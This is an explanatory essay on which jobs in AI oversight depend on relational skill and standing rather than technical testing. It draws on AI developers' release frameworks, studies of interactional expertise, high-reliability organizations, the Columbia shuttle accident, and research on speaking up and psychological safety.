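# Which human roles in AI oversight rely on relational rather than technical skill

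## What does AI oversight involve, and which of its skills are relational?

AI oversight is the work of keeping AI systems, and the companies that build them, in check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its use creates too much risk. "Deliberate" here means that an organization has assigned the job to someone and trained that person for it. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written scan report is doing oversight, and so is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient complaints to demand that the vendor retrain the system. At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, oversight also includes deciding whether to release a model to the public.

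A hypothetical case illustrates the main oversight functions, or recurring jobs. A safety tester at a frontier developer runs a routine test and finds that a new model is unexpectedly good at helping users break into computer networks. Colleagues try red teaming, or probing the model as an adversary would, and get even more worrying results. The tester escalates the warning to someone with the authority to act on it. A review committee wants a second opinion, so the company lets an outside evaluator repeat the tests. Staff also consult the hospitals and power companies that an attack would hit. An executive weighs all this and halts the release. If her managers had done nothing about the warning, the tester could have become a whistleblower and reported the danger to people above them or outside the company.

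Large developers have written down parts of this path. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), every new frontier model goes through automated tests before release, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can call for safeguards, ask for deeper testing or recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) adds a process for handling incidents, which can come to light through employee warnings, automated monitoring or user complaints. At Anthropic, experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, normally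 learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

Neither procedure relies on test scores alone. OpenAI's advisory group weighs the scores against everything else it knows, which the company calls "holistic judgment", and then has to persuade the leadership to accept its recommendation.

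### Skills, positions and rules

Technical evaluation means finding out what a system does or can do by testing, measuring or analysing it. Relational skill is the ability to win trust, negotiate and persuade so that other people share information or act. Organizational standing is how much influence a person has in an organization through rank, reputation or allies. Decision rights are written rules on who may take decisions such as stopping a test or blocking a release.

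Standing is distinct from skill because a rule can confer part of it overnight, though the two are easy to confuse because people who are good at winning trust tend to accumulate standing. Under Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, receives reports of non-compliance and settles how to interpret the policy. A stranger appointed to that post would hold those powers on the first day, but would still lack the reputation and allies that also contribute to standing. The stranger would also share the final decision on a Risk Report with a chief executive who probably has plenty of both.

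Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act similarly lists authority separately from competence and training, and requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems have all three, along with support. A company can train someone to oversee a system without giving them the authority to stop it.

### Two questions for each task

Red teaming and escalation each involve several kinds of task, so they are too broad to call technical or relational. The method here is to split each function into tasks and ask two questions about each task. Would a newcomer with equal technical skill but no relationships or rank fail at it? Would a trusted colleague without technical knowledge fail at it? These questions give a rough sorting of the tasks in the imagined case.

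| Task | Newcomer with equal technical ability, no ties or rank | Trusted colleague with no technical knowledge | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a standard automated test | Succeeds | Fails | Technical evaluation |
| Get a warning onto a busy committee's agenda | Often fails | Often succeeds | Relational skill or standing |
| Persuade a product team to wait for a further test | Often fails | Fails once the team asks how the test works | Technical knowledge, with relational skill or standing |
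| Refuse approval for a release | Fails without the right to refuse | Can refuse with that right, but on other people's word | Decision rights and an understanding of the evidence |

A newcomer lacks both relationships and rank, so a newcomer's failure does not show which one caused it. One way to tell is to check whether the failure disappears when the newcomer is given a written right. A rule that guarantees any employee a hearing before the committee would largely fix the agenda problem. A written right would do much less for a tester who needs a product team to mention a worry that nobody has written down, because people can comply with a duty to answer questions and still volunteer nothing.

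### Talking competently with specialists

Many oversight tasks require technical knowledge that a newcomer lacks and that being trusted by colleagues doesn't supply. Someone who presents a test result to a committee doesn't need to be able to build the test, but has to know what it measures and which objections to it are serious. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) call this middle level of knowledge "interactional expertise", which is enough to talk with a field's specialists in a way that interests them. They distinguish it from "contributory expertise", which is enough to contribute to the field. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) argues that a person can acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in a field's conversation, without ever practising it, and that the resulting understanding can be as good as a practitioner's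 for making technical judgements.

Harry Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves and could discuss their work over lunch, although he could not do a calculation or help build the apparatus. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a gravitational-wave physicist. Nine others in the field then read the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven could not tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the physicist. In a later test with eight questions and a maximum of 32 points, specialists gave Collins 25 and their fellow specialists an average of 27. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' department averaged 19, and two social scientists scored 17.

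These tests were small and covered one unusually dedicated man, and the first excluded mathematical questions. But the neighbouring physicists scored low, so a general technical background did not substitute for contact with the particular specialists. In AI oversight, that is a reason to doubt that a good software engineer could follow a dispute about biological risk. The ability also fades. By the later test Collins was less involved in the field, and he marked down some physicists' answers because he had missed a change in their thinking about one source of noise.

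Collins had the most trouble recovering the knowledge of whom to take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that looked respectable, but when Collins asked around, he found that nobody else had read it. Weber had lost so much credibility that his colleagues felt no need to. Collins calls this judgement "domain-specific discrimination" and thinks it takes years to learn, whereas a few emails can fill a gap in technical knowledge. Someone who reviews warnings inside an AI company needs both technical knowledge and this judgement, which nobody can learn from documents.

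Interactional expertise is a form of knowledge rather than charm, and a person may have it and still persuade nobody. It is partly relational because people can acquire it only through conversation with specialists, who have to be willing to talk. Without it, people who know a great deal can go unheard. After fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in the north of England, local sheep farmers knew things about their animals and land that government scientists did not. According to Collins and Evans, the farmers had little impact because they could not speak the scientists' language and the scientists made no effort to learn theirs. It would have been enough for one side to learn the other's language, or for a go-between to talk with both.

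Some job descriptions in AI companies ask for such a go-between. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company wanted experience in fields such as large-scale technical systems, security or safety governance, as well as the ability to translate research findings into operational controls. Collins and Evans warn, however, against "interactional expertise lite", in which people use the term to justify joining technical debates without showing that they have the knowledge; attending many meetings with engineers is weak evidence of that knowledge.

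### Knowing and being able to act

The most exact account of what an overseer needs comes from a group of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person is effective at oversight if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
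- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or long stretches of boredom can prevent;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

The requirement of causal power rules out an observer who can only watch a risk turn into harm. It also rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where people disregard the overseer's actions by default. A company that invites objections and never acts on them has given its staff a pseudo-option. A button that would halt a whole production line at great cost is unattractive, but it still counts as a real option. Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes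 the conditions easier to meet, not as a condition itself, so a highly competent tester without causal power is still ineffective by their definition.

Overseers who lack power may also feel that they know less. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended in a drone crash, in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns how people felt and is weak evidence of how much they knew.

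The four conditions do not include relational skill, probably because Sterz and colleagues mostly have in mind one person who watches one system and can step in, like the worker beside a factory robot. In a frontier developer, the conditions are usually spread over several people. The tester has the epistemic access and an executive three levels up has the causal power, so the company meets all four conditions only if the tester's knowledge reaches the executive. Gaube and colleagues come closer to this situation by breaking the ability to intervene into authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with other overseers. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

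### A worked example

A small calculation shows why the passage between people can matter more than the test. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that testers detect a given danger with probability 0.9. Once they have detected it, someone reports it with probability 0.5. The people who receive the report believe it with probability 0.5, and if they believe it they act with probability 0.8. The share of dangers that the company stops is then

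0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.18, or 18%.

Better tests that raise detection to 0.99 lift the result to 19.8%, while raising reporting from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts it to 28.8%. These increases are unequal, since reporting rises by thirty points and detection by only nine. But a nine-point rise in reporting would still give 21.2%, and even perfect detection would give only 20%. Improving the weakest stage helps most, so if the tests caught only three dangers in ten, improving them would raise the result most.

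Multiplying the figures is valid as long as each one is conditional on the stage before. The comparison also assumes that a change at one stage doesn't affect the others, which is often false. Reporting depends partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can speak up without punishment or humiliation, and a team that feels safer may also report more doubtful cases. If this lowered the probability that a warning is believed from 0.5 to 0.3, the company would stop 17.3% of dangers, slightly fewer than at the start. A better test can raise that probability, because a clear result is easier to believe. The calculation also assumes that a warning gets only one chance. A second, independent person who might report the same danger would raise the reporting figure even if no one became more willing to speak up.

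The largest omission is false alarms. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who acts on weaker cues catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms. For this reason OpenAI says it wants tests with both "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. The 0.9 in the example is recall, and the sum doesn't include precision.

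Suppose that ten models in every hundred are dangerous. The tests flag nine of the ten, but also nine of the ninety safe ones, so half of all alarms are real. If reporters and managers cannot tell real alarms from false ones, the company will halt as many safe releases as dangerous ones. The testers then lower the threshold for an alarm. They now catch 99% of dangerous models but flag 27 safe ones, so only about 27% of alarms are real. If managers' belief in the reports falls to match, from 0.5 to 0.27, the share of dangerous models stopped drops from 18% to about 11%, even though the tests miss only 1% of them. A tester who has seen this happen has a reason not to report the next doubtful result, which lowers the reporting figure too.

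## What have hazardous industries learned about who gets heard?

Like an AI tester who keeps quiet after a run of false alarms, nurses, deckhands and rocket engineers have had to decide whether a doubtful sign was worth an argument with someone senior. Researchers have spent about forty years studying why some organizations listen to such people and others don't. Much of this work uses the term "safety culture" for the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organization treats danger in daily work. Nuclear safety experts popularized the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident because they wanted to describe causes that lay in people's attitudes as well as in the reactor.

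### Organizations that ought to have failed more often

Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dates the start of high-reliability research to the mid-1980s, when she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin worked together at Berkeley. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. The group did fieldwork at three organizations that had to avoid serious failure: the US air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and the Californian power company Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, noted that these organizations had very few disasters, although organization theory predicted that people running intricate and dangerous technology at speed would have them regularly. The researchers called such bodies high-reliability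 organizations.

Long experience cannot be the whole explanation. Power companies and air traffic control choose staff carefully, train them for years and keep teams together. But in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts point out that the Navy performs very well with a young and largely inexperienced crew. Half of a carrier's officers leave each year, and the ship has to rebuild its working arrangements from scratch about every eighteen months.

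Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the field's observations into five habits, which they explained to managers in the book *Managing the Unexpected*. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of the same ideas, presents them as lessons in a daily "struggle for alertness":

- preoccupation with failure: staff treat small errors and near misses as signs of something larger, and start each day expecting it to go badly;
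- reluctance to simplify: they distrust labels that make a new problem look like an old one;
- sensitivity to operations: managers keep track of what is happening on the shop floor, which may differ from the plan;
- commitment to resilience: the organization trains people and keeps resources spare so that it can contain a failure after it starts;
- deference to expertise: the person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever that person's rank.

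### Deference to expertise

The carrier studies contain the clearest example of deference to expertise. Rochlin and colleagues expected a warship to run on formal orders and salutes, since it has a steep hierarchy and stronger means of enforcing it than any civilian employer. During flight operations, they found that the crew worked together in a way closer to that of peers. Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to stop all flying on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may review the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly praise one who was right.

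On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, a nineteen-year-old sailor three weeks into the job who spots a loose bolt where an aircraft is about to land can stop flying with a signal. In most workplaces, this person would have to find a supervisor, explain the problem and win the argument. Because the Navy gives sailors the right to make this decision themselves, the task doesn't depend on their relational skill or standing. But the right is only useful if officers don't punish sailors for false alarms. If one sailor lost a promotion over a false alarm, the others would soon regard the right as a "pseudo-option", the term Sterz and colleagues use for a stop button that does nothing.

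The sailor's authority is also temporary. La Porte and Consolini describe organizations where people mostly follow rank and written procedure on quiet days, but defer to whoever has the needed skill when traffic builds up. In an emergency, they take up roles they have rehearsed. The ordinary hierarchy returns when the pressure drops.

Somebody still has to recognize who is best informed. This is fairly easy on a flight deck, where coloured jerseys show each sailor's job, but elsewhere it takes judgement. Weick and Sutcliffe count credibility, trust and attentiveness as part of expertise, alongside knowledge of the subject, and they expect experts to hand over decisions that go beyond what they know. An organization can therefore defer to a person with a strong reputation when somebody else has the relevant knowledge, as NASA's managers did in January 2003.

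### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and made a hole in the heat shield of the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot air entered the hole and melted the wing's structure from inside. All seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to NASA's history and organization as to the foam. The board's staff examined more than 30,000 documents and held over 200 formal interviews, and the report traces almost hour by hour how a warning about the foam strike moved through NASA.

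Engineers who reviewed the launch film saw the strike the next day. It was larger than any they had seen before, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. The US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and NASA staff and contractors asked for pictures through three separate channels.

| Day of flight | Who asked | Route | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the film | In person, to Wayne Hale, a launch manager | Hale telephoned a Defense Department representative on day 7 |
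| 6 | Bob White, a manager at the main contractor, whose employees were worried | By telephone, to Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin rang a military support office and described the call as information gathering |
| 6 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team | By e-mail, to Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack wrote back the next day that the shuttle's managers were not asking for outside help |

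Hale looked well placed to get the pictures. He held a Top Secret clearance and knew the procedure for military imaging from his time as a flight director, according to the section of the board's report that Spaceflight Now published. But he called an officer who was not the designated contact, without permission from Linda Ham, who chaired the team in charge of major decisions during the flight, the Mission Management Team.

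Austin told Ham about the requests on day 7. Ham asked who wanted the pictures, then asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. They all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers whose job was to work out what the foam had done. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham also worried that turning the shuttle for a photograph would interrupt its science experiments, and according to somebody's notes, she said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". After the accident, NASA engineers examined that belief and concluded that if managers had known for certain about the damage before day 7, they could conceivably have sent the shuttle Atlantis to fetch the crew.

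Rocha's request had gone to the wrong part of NASA. His group should have become a "Tiger Team" under standing procedures, with defined duties and a link to the flight's managers. Nobody gave it that status, so it worked with no guidance except a deadline. Its members felt more comfortable with their own chain of command and sent the request up through the engineering department. The board found that managers therefore saw the request as "a non-critical engineering desire rather than a critical operational need".

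The engineers then mistook the refusal for a final answer to their own request, when it was partly a response to the calls Hale and Austin had made. They also heard that they would get pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage was bad to get photographs, but they could not tell how bad it was without them.

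Rocha called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" in an e-mail that he printed and showed to a colleague but never sent. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. On day 8 Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the request through her own department. Rocha declined because he doubted that managers would reverse their decision without firm data. Conte raised it anyway with a flight director, who checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue".

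#### What the board found about engineers' standing

The board described an unofficial hierarchy among NASA's departments that hindered communication. Members of the Debris Assessment Team said that if they had argued harder, their peers and managers might have singled them out for ridicule. Engineers normally have to show that a flight is safe, but the managers required these engineers to show that it was unsafe. The board noted that managers asked who was requesting the photographs before asking whether the request made sense.

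Those same managers didn't insist on formal channels when they wanted advice themselves. They relied on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer with close connections to the shuttle's management, who told them before the engineers had finished any analysis that the strike was a maintenance problem. Schomburg was an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but not on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, where the first reports suggested the foam might have hit. Nobody asked about the limits of his knowledge. The managers thought they were deferring to expertise, but they lacked what Collins calls domain-specific discrimination and went by Schomburg's standing instead.

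Formal rank did not help much either. A headquarters manager raised the imaging request with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, who left the matter to the shuttle's managers. Safety representatives attended the meetings of all the groups involved and had some right to object, but they made no recorded objection, and the board called them "passive".

The engineers' own analysis was also flawed. They estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which other engineers had checked only against debris of up to three cubic inches, and the piece of foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage in small impacts. By 27 January Rocha and his colleagues had agreed that the foam did not endanger the flight, though most of the structural engineers still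 wanted photographs. Poor technical evaluation and poor communication made each other worse, since the engineers would have corrected the calculation if they had had a photograph.

Much of the remaining doubt disappeared within an hour. At seven in the morning on 24 January, the engineers presented their results with many warnings about uncertainty. At eight, Don McCormack, the manager who had heard them, summarized the results to the Mission Management Team without the engineers' charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham kept asking whether the problem was only one of repairs after landing, and nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes contained nothing about the foam. A go-between has to pass on the doubts as well as the conclusion, and McCormack needed technical understanding to know which doubts mattered.

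The board recommended that NASA make photographing every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement. Nobody would then have to ask for pictures, so getting them would not depend on whether the person who wanted them was persuasive or well connected. The board also wanted an independent safety function with authority to halt preparations for a flight or step in after launch. It saw "certain merits" in reforming management practices but thought changing the organization's structure was most likely to work.

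### Normalization of deviance

The managers' calm had developed over earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 shuttle accident. Engineers had noticed that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the booster rockets, contrary to the design. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they came to consider more damage acceptable. Vaughan argues that they were following a standard that had shifted gradually, rather than knowingly breaking rules.

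Foam had been falling off shuttles for 22 years before Columbia's last flight. Two flights earlier, a piece had dented a cover on one of the boosters, and the review before the next launch accepted foam loss as a known risk. Ham reread the reasoning during Columbia's flight and wrote to her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". She seems to have been worried at that point about the next mission, which she was to help manage and which was due in about a month. If the old reasoning was wrong, NASA would have to delay that mission.

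Normalization makes a warning harder to give. Many of the people who heard about Columbia's wing had taken part in the review where foam loss was accepted, so anyone who called the strike dangerous was also telling them they had approved a bad argument.

### Who speaks up, and what makes them do it

Columbia is a single case, and its investigators knew how it ended. Experiments in hospitals give better evidence about cause. *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomized trial with 55 medical students at a Brooklyn hospital. The students learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it, and each then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon followed one of two randomly assigned scripts. In one he encouraged the student, saying, for example,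 "Your opinion is important." In the other he told the student, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Under both scripts, he then deliberately gave a wrong instruction, telling the student to cut without burning.

The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. The groups did not differ significantly in personality, sex or level of training. Because the researchers assigned the scripts at random, the surgeon's manner caused the difference.

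With so few students, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a standard approximation puts the true gap between about 30 and 75 percentage points. The students were also beginners in a simulator who would probably never work for this surgeon, so the trial doesn't show how much a few kind words would do for an employee with a mortgage and a record of past arguments. It still gives a sense of scale. In the previous section's invented chain of probabilities, a company would stop about 11% of all dangers if its testers reported 30% of those they detected, and nearly 30% if they reported 82%, with the tests and managers' beliefs unchanged.

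Attempts to train the junior person have had less success. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) randomly assigned practising anaesthesiologists in Boston to a workshop on speaking up, then observed them in a simulated operation where a surgeon, a nurse or a fellow anaesthesiologist gave them cause to object. The workshop did not bring the improvement they had hoped for. The literature review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* includes more encouraging results, with two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after an intervention and three in which more people felt able to. But people who feel able to object in a classroom may still not object in an operating theatre, and the two randomized trials suggest that a company should work on its managers' behaviour before it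 sends its testers on a course.

Rank matters in ordinary hospital work too. In *To err is human. To speak up?*, Murphy reports for the American Medical Association on a survey in which junior doctors were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior physician than by a nurse or a peer. In *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016), 18 surgical trainees told interviewers that they felt torn between their duty to the patient and their supervisor's right to decide. They mostly raised concerns as questions. It takes subtle relational skill to test a decision this way without appearing to challenge it, but the concern behind the question is easy to miss. Rocha's request for photographs was also a question: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

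### Why better teams can report more errors

The best-known finding about speaking up began as a result that seemed backwards. Amy Edmondson, now at Harvard Business School, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Medical investigators counted drug errors for six months by reading patients' charts, visiting the wards and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

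Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and the units with better ratings had more of them. The detected error rate correlated at 0.74 with nurses' ratings of their manager's coaching and at 0.76 with staff ratings of the unit's performance (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Edmondson attributed this to people in the better-led units being more willing to report mistakes.

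Two features of the data support her. Errors that came to light only through voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts, ranked the units by how openly people talked about mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. But this is a correlation across eight units, and Edmondson accepts that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they admitted, so the well-led units may have made more mistakes or fewer.

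Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes some of the differences. Managers in the more punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse in one of them said after a mistake that she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the open units often wore hospital scrubs and talked about their own errors. These differences appeared between wards of the same hospital, and Edmondson attributes them to small groups of four to twenty people. A frontier developer could therefore have an excellent average score in a staff survey but still have one frightened team, and that team might run its most important tests.

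Edmondson later called the climate of the open units "psychological safety", and tested the idea in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples, with more than 22,000 people, in *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension* (2017). They found that people in psychologically safer teams share more information, learn more from one another and perform better. Combining studies makes these correlations more precise but doesn't show that safety causes the better results, since success could also make a team feel safe. Many of the underlying studies also asked people about their team's climate and their own behaviour at the same time.

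Incident counts are therefore hard to interpret in AI oversight. If one developer's staff report forty worrying results in a year and another's report four, the first developer may be more dangerous, or its staff may just be more willing to report problems. To tell which, an outsider would need a search for problems that doesn't depend on people coming forward, like Edmondson's chart review.

### Relational coordination

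Research on speaking up mostly concerns junior and senior people, but many oversight tasks involve departments that have no authority over each other. *Revisiting Relational Coordination* describes how Jody Hoffer Gittell, a management researcher, began studying relationships like these in the early 1990s by watching airline staff prepare flights for departure. She used the term "relational coordination" for frequent, timely, accurate and problem-solving communication between people who share goals and knowledge and respect one another's work.

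In 1997 Gittell and her colleagues measured relational coordination among the staff who treated patients for hip and knee replacements at nine hospitals in Boston, New York and Dallas. They collected questionnaires from 338 care providers and 878 patients. Where staff coordinated better, patients rated their care more highly, went home sooner and had somewhat less pain after the operation. The link with ratings of care was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), while the link with pain only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.041). Shared goals and mutual respect among staff were also associated with better movement after the operation.

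These are also correlations, and a well-funded hospital might have both friendlier staff and better surgeons. The hospitals' average coordination scores ranged only from 3.86 to 4.22 on a five-point scale. The National Center for Interprofessional Practice and Education's *Relational Coordination Scale* reports that only 51% of the care providers replied, and that response rates varied by profession and hospital. Overworked people who got on badly with their colleagues may have been less likely to reply.

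In a study of nine hospitals, *A Social Capital Model of High Performance Work Systems*, Gittell, Seidner and Wimbush found better coordination where managers had adopted formal practices that bring different professions together, such as hiring for teamwork and holding meetings across departments. Better coordination in turn predicted quality and efficiency. A survey can't establish that the practices caused these results, but if they did, a company can improve coordination without relying on unusually likeable people. For example, it can put a safety tester and a product manager in the same weekly meeting and measure both on the same result.

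### The case that some systems defeat good culture

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that culture could do nearly so much. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he identified two properties that make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. A system is "interactively complex" if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. It is "tightly coupled" if one event follows another so quickly, or so rigidly, that people have no time to step in. Staff on the spot in a complex system need the freedom to improvise, because no rule covers a surprise, but a tightly coupled system needs central control and drilled obedience, because there is no time for discussion. Perrow argued that a system with both properties needs these two opposite kinds of organization at once, so deference to expertise would help with the complexity but not with the tight coupling.

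Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion, so it looked like a success for the high-reliability school. Sagan searched the archives and found a long series of near misses, some of which the safety measures had helped to cause. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, in Greenland. Part of its job was to watch over the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the radar station, or one of its bombs had exploded, the accident might have looked to commanders like an attack.

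Sagan also found that military units had reasons to hide their mistakes or explain them away. This is an objection to the high-reliability school's faith in learning from near misses, since the people who know most about a near miss often have the most to lose from an honest account. A second safeguard can also make people careless about the first. In Columbia's case, several safety officials knew of the request for photographs, and each left it to somebody else.

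Critics also say that the high-reliability researchers chose organizations with good records and described what people did there. They did not compare them with organizations that deferred to expertise and worried about small failures but had disasters anyway, so they could not show that these habits made the difference. The engineers and management scholars Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both schools. They argue that air traffic control does not refute Perrow, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct an error. They also object to equating reliability with safety, because a system can cause harm even when every component always works as designed.

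La Porte and his colleagues replied that they had described how certain organizations work and had never promised that others could copy them. Their account of authority that shifts with the pace of work also bears on Perrow's dilemma, because an organization can be centralized at some times and improvise at others. That doesn't help when people have only seconds to respond to a surprise. The charge of picking successes is harder to answer from the carrier studies alone. The hospital research partly avoids this problem because Edmondson and Gittell compared stronger and weaker units, and the surgeon trial avoids it completely. But the trial supports a much narrower claim than the theory. It shows that a senior person's manner affects whether a junior one objects, but not whether five habits prevent disasters.

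The Columbia board drew on both schools. It thought high-reliability theory "extremely useful in describing the culture that should exist", and it accepted Perrow's warning that extra layers of protection add complexity and can cause failures of their own. It also pointed to the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Staff there insist on hearing minority opinions and send written recommendations through more than one channel. This programme, too, was picked for its success, though the investigators could at least compare it with NASA's failure.

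### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

There is a good argument that the lessons from aircraft carriers don't transfer to AI development. Carrier crews repeat the same few operations thousands of times, so a sailor knows what a normal landing looks like and can recognize a bad one. A tester at a frontier developer works on a model that nobody has run before, with tests that may be only months old. If the tester sees a strange result, there may be no agreed normal to compare it with, and competent colleagues will disagree about what it means. A right to halt everything at the sight of danger is effective when people largely agree on what danger looks like. Without that agreement, testers might stop the work every week, or be too unsure of themselves to ever stop it.

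Even the surgeon trial has this weakness. The students had just learned to burn before cutting, so they knew the instruction was wrong. The trial measured their willingness to point out a clear breach of a settled procedure. People overseeing a new model seldom see such a clear breach, and nobody knows whether an encouraging manager would have as large an effect on a tester who was only sixty per cent sure that something was wrong.

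In AI companies, deference to expertise could hand the decision to the least neutral people. Those who know most about a model are often the people who built it, and they may own shares in the company and want to see the model released. Schomburg had no such stake, as far as the board reported, yet others still gave his confidence too much weight. Air traffic controllers also work under different pressures. Governments and the public demand that they never fail and will accept delays to that end, but a frontier developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

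The contrast with aviation is easy to overdraw, though. Columbia's engineers weren't following a settled procedure either. They faced an impact far outside their experience, with an unsuitable tool and experts who disagreed, which is not a bad description of an AI developer with an alarming test result. What they lacked was a way to get more information without first winning an argument about how bad the news was. And the carriers manage with young crews and officers who soon move on, so an organization doesn't need decades of shared experience before it can listen to junior people. (The Navy's written procedures do stay on board when the sailors leave, and AI companies have fewer of those to pass on.)

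Perrow's idea of coupling helps show where the lessons fit best. Before release, a frontier developer's work is loosely coupled. A launch can safely wait a week, which leaves time to find the best-informed person and check where that person's knowledge ends. After release, an AI agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone reads the first one. Deferring to a human expert is too slow for that, so oversight has to rely more on automatic limits and rehearsed roles.

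A developer can also grant some rights before experts agree on the signs of danger. It could let any tester commission one further test before a release without showing a "mandatory need", much as the Columbia board wanted NASA to photograph every flight. A false alarm would then take a few days of testing, whereas a mistaken halt might lose a launch, so managers would have less reason to resent the person who raised it. The tester would still need the technical knowledge to choose the right test, and other people would still have to take the result seriously.

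## How do safety staff inside AI companies get decisions changed?

A tester with an alarming result often has to convince a product team that doesn't report to her, or an executive with a launch date to meet. In *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) describe in detail how people do this. They interviewed 22 employees who press for "responsible AI", the technology industry's name for efforts to stop AI products from being unfair, invading people's privacy or doing other harm. Eight had this work in their job descriptions, six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised the subject when it came up in their ordinary jobs.

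Sixteen of them worked for the same large company as two of the researchers, Passi and Vorvoreanu, who are affiliated with Microsoft. The interviewees knew the research group's reputation and seem to have spoken frankly. One said, in coarser terms, that the top executives didn't care at all. But they may have left out colleagues or subjects they didn't feel safe discussing with researchers from their own company. The six people from other organizations described very similar difficulties.

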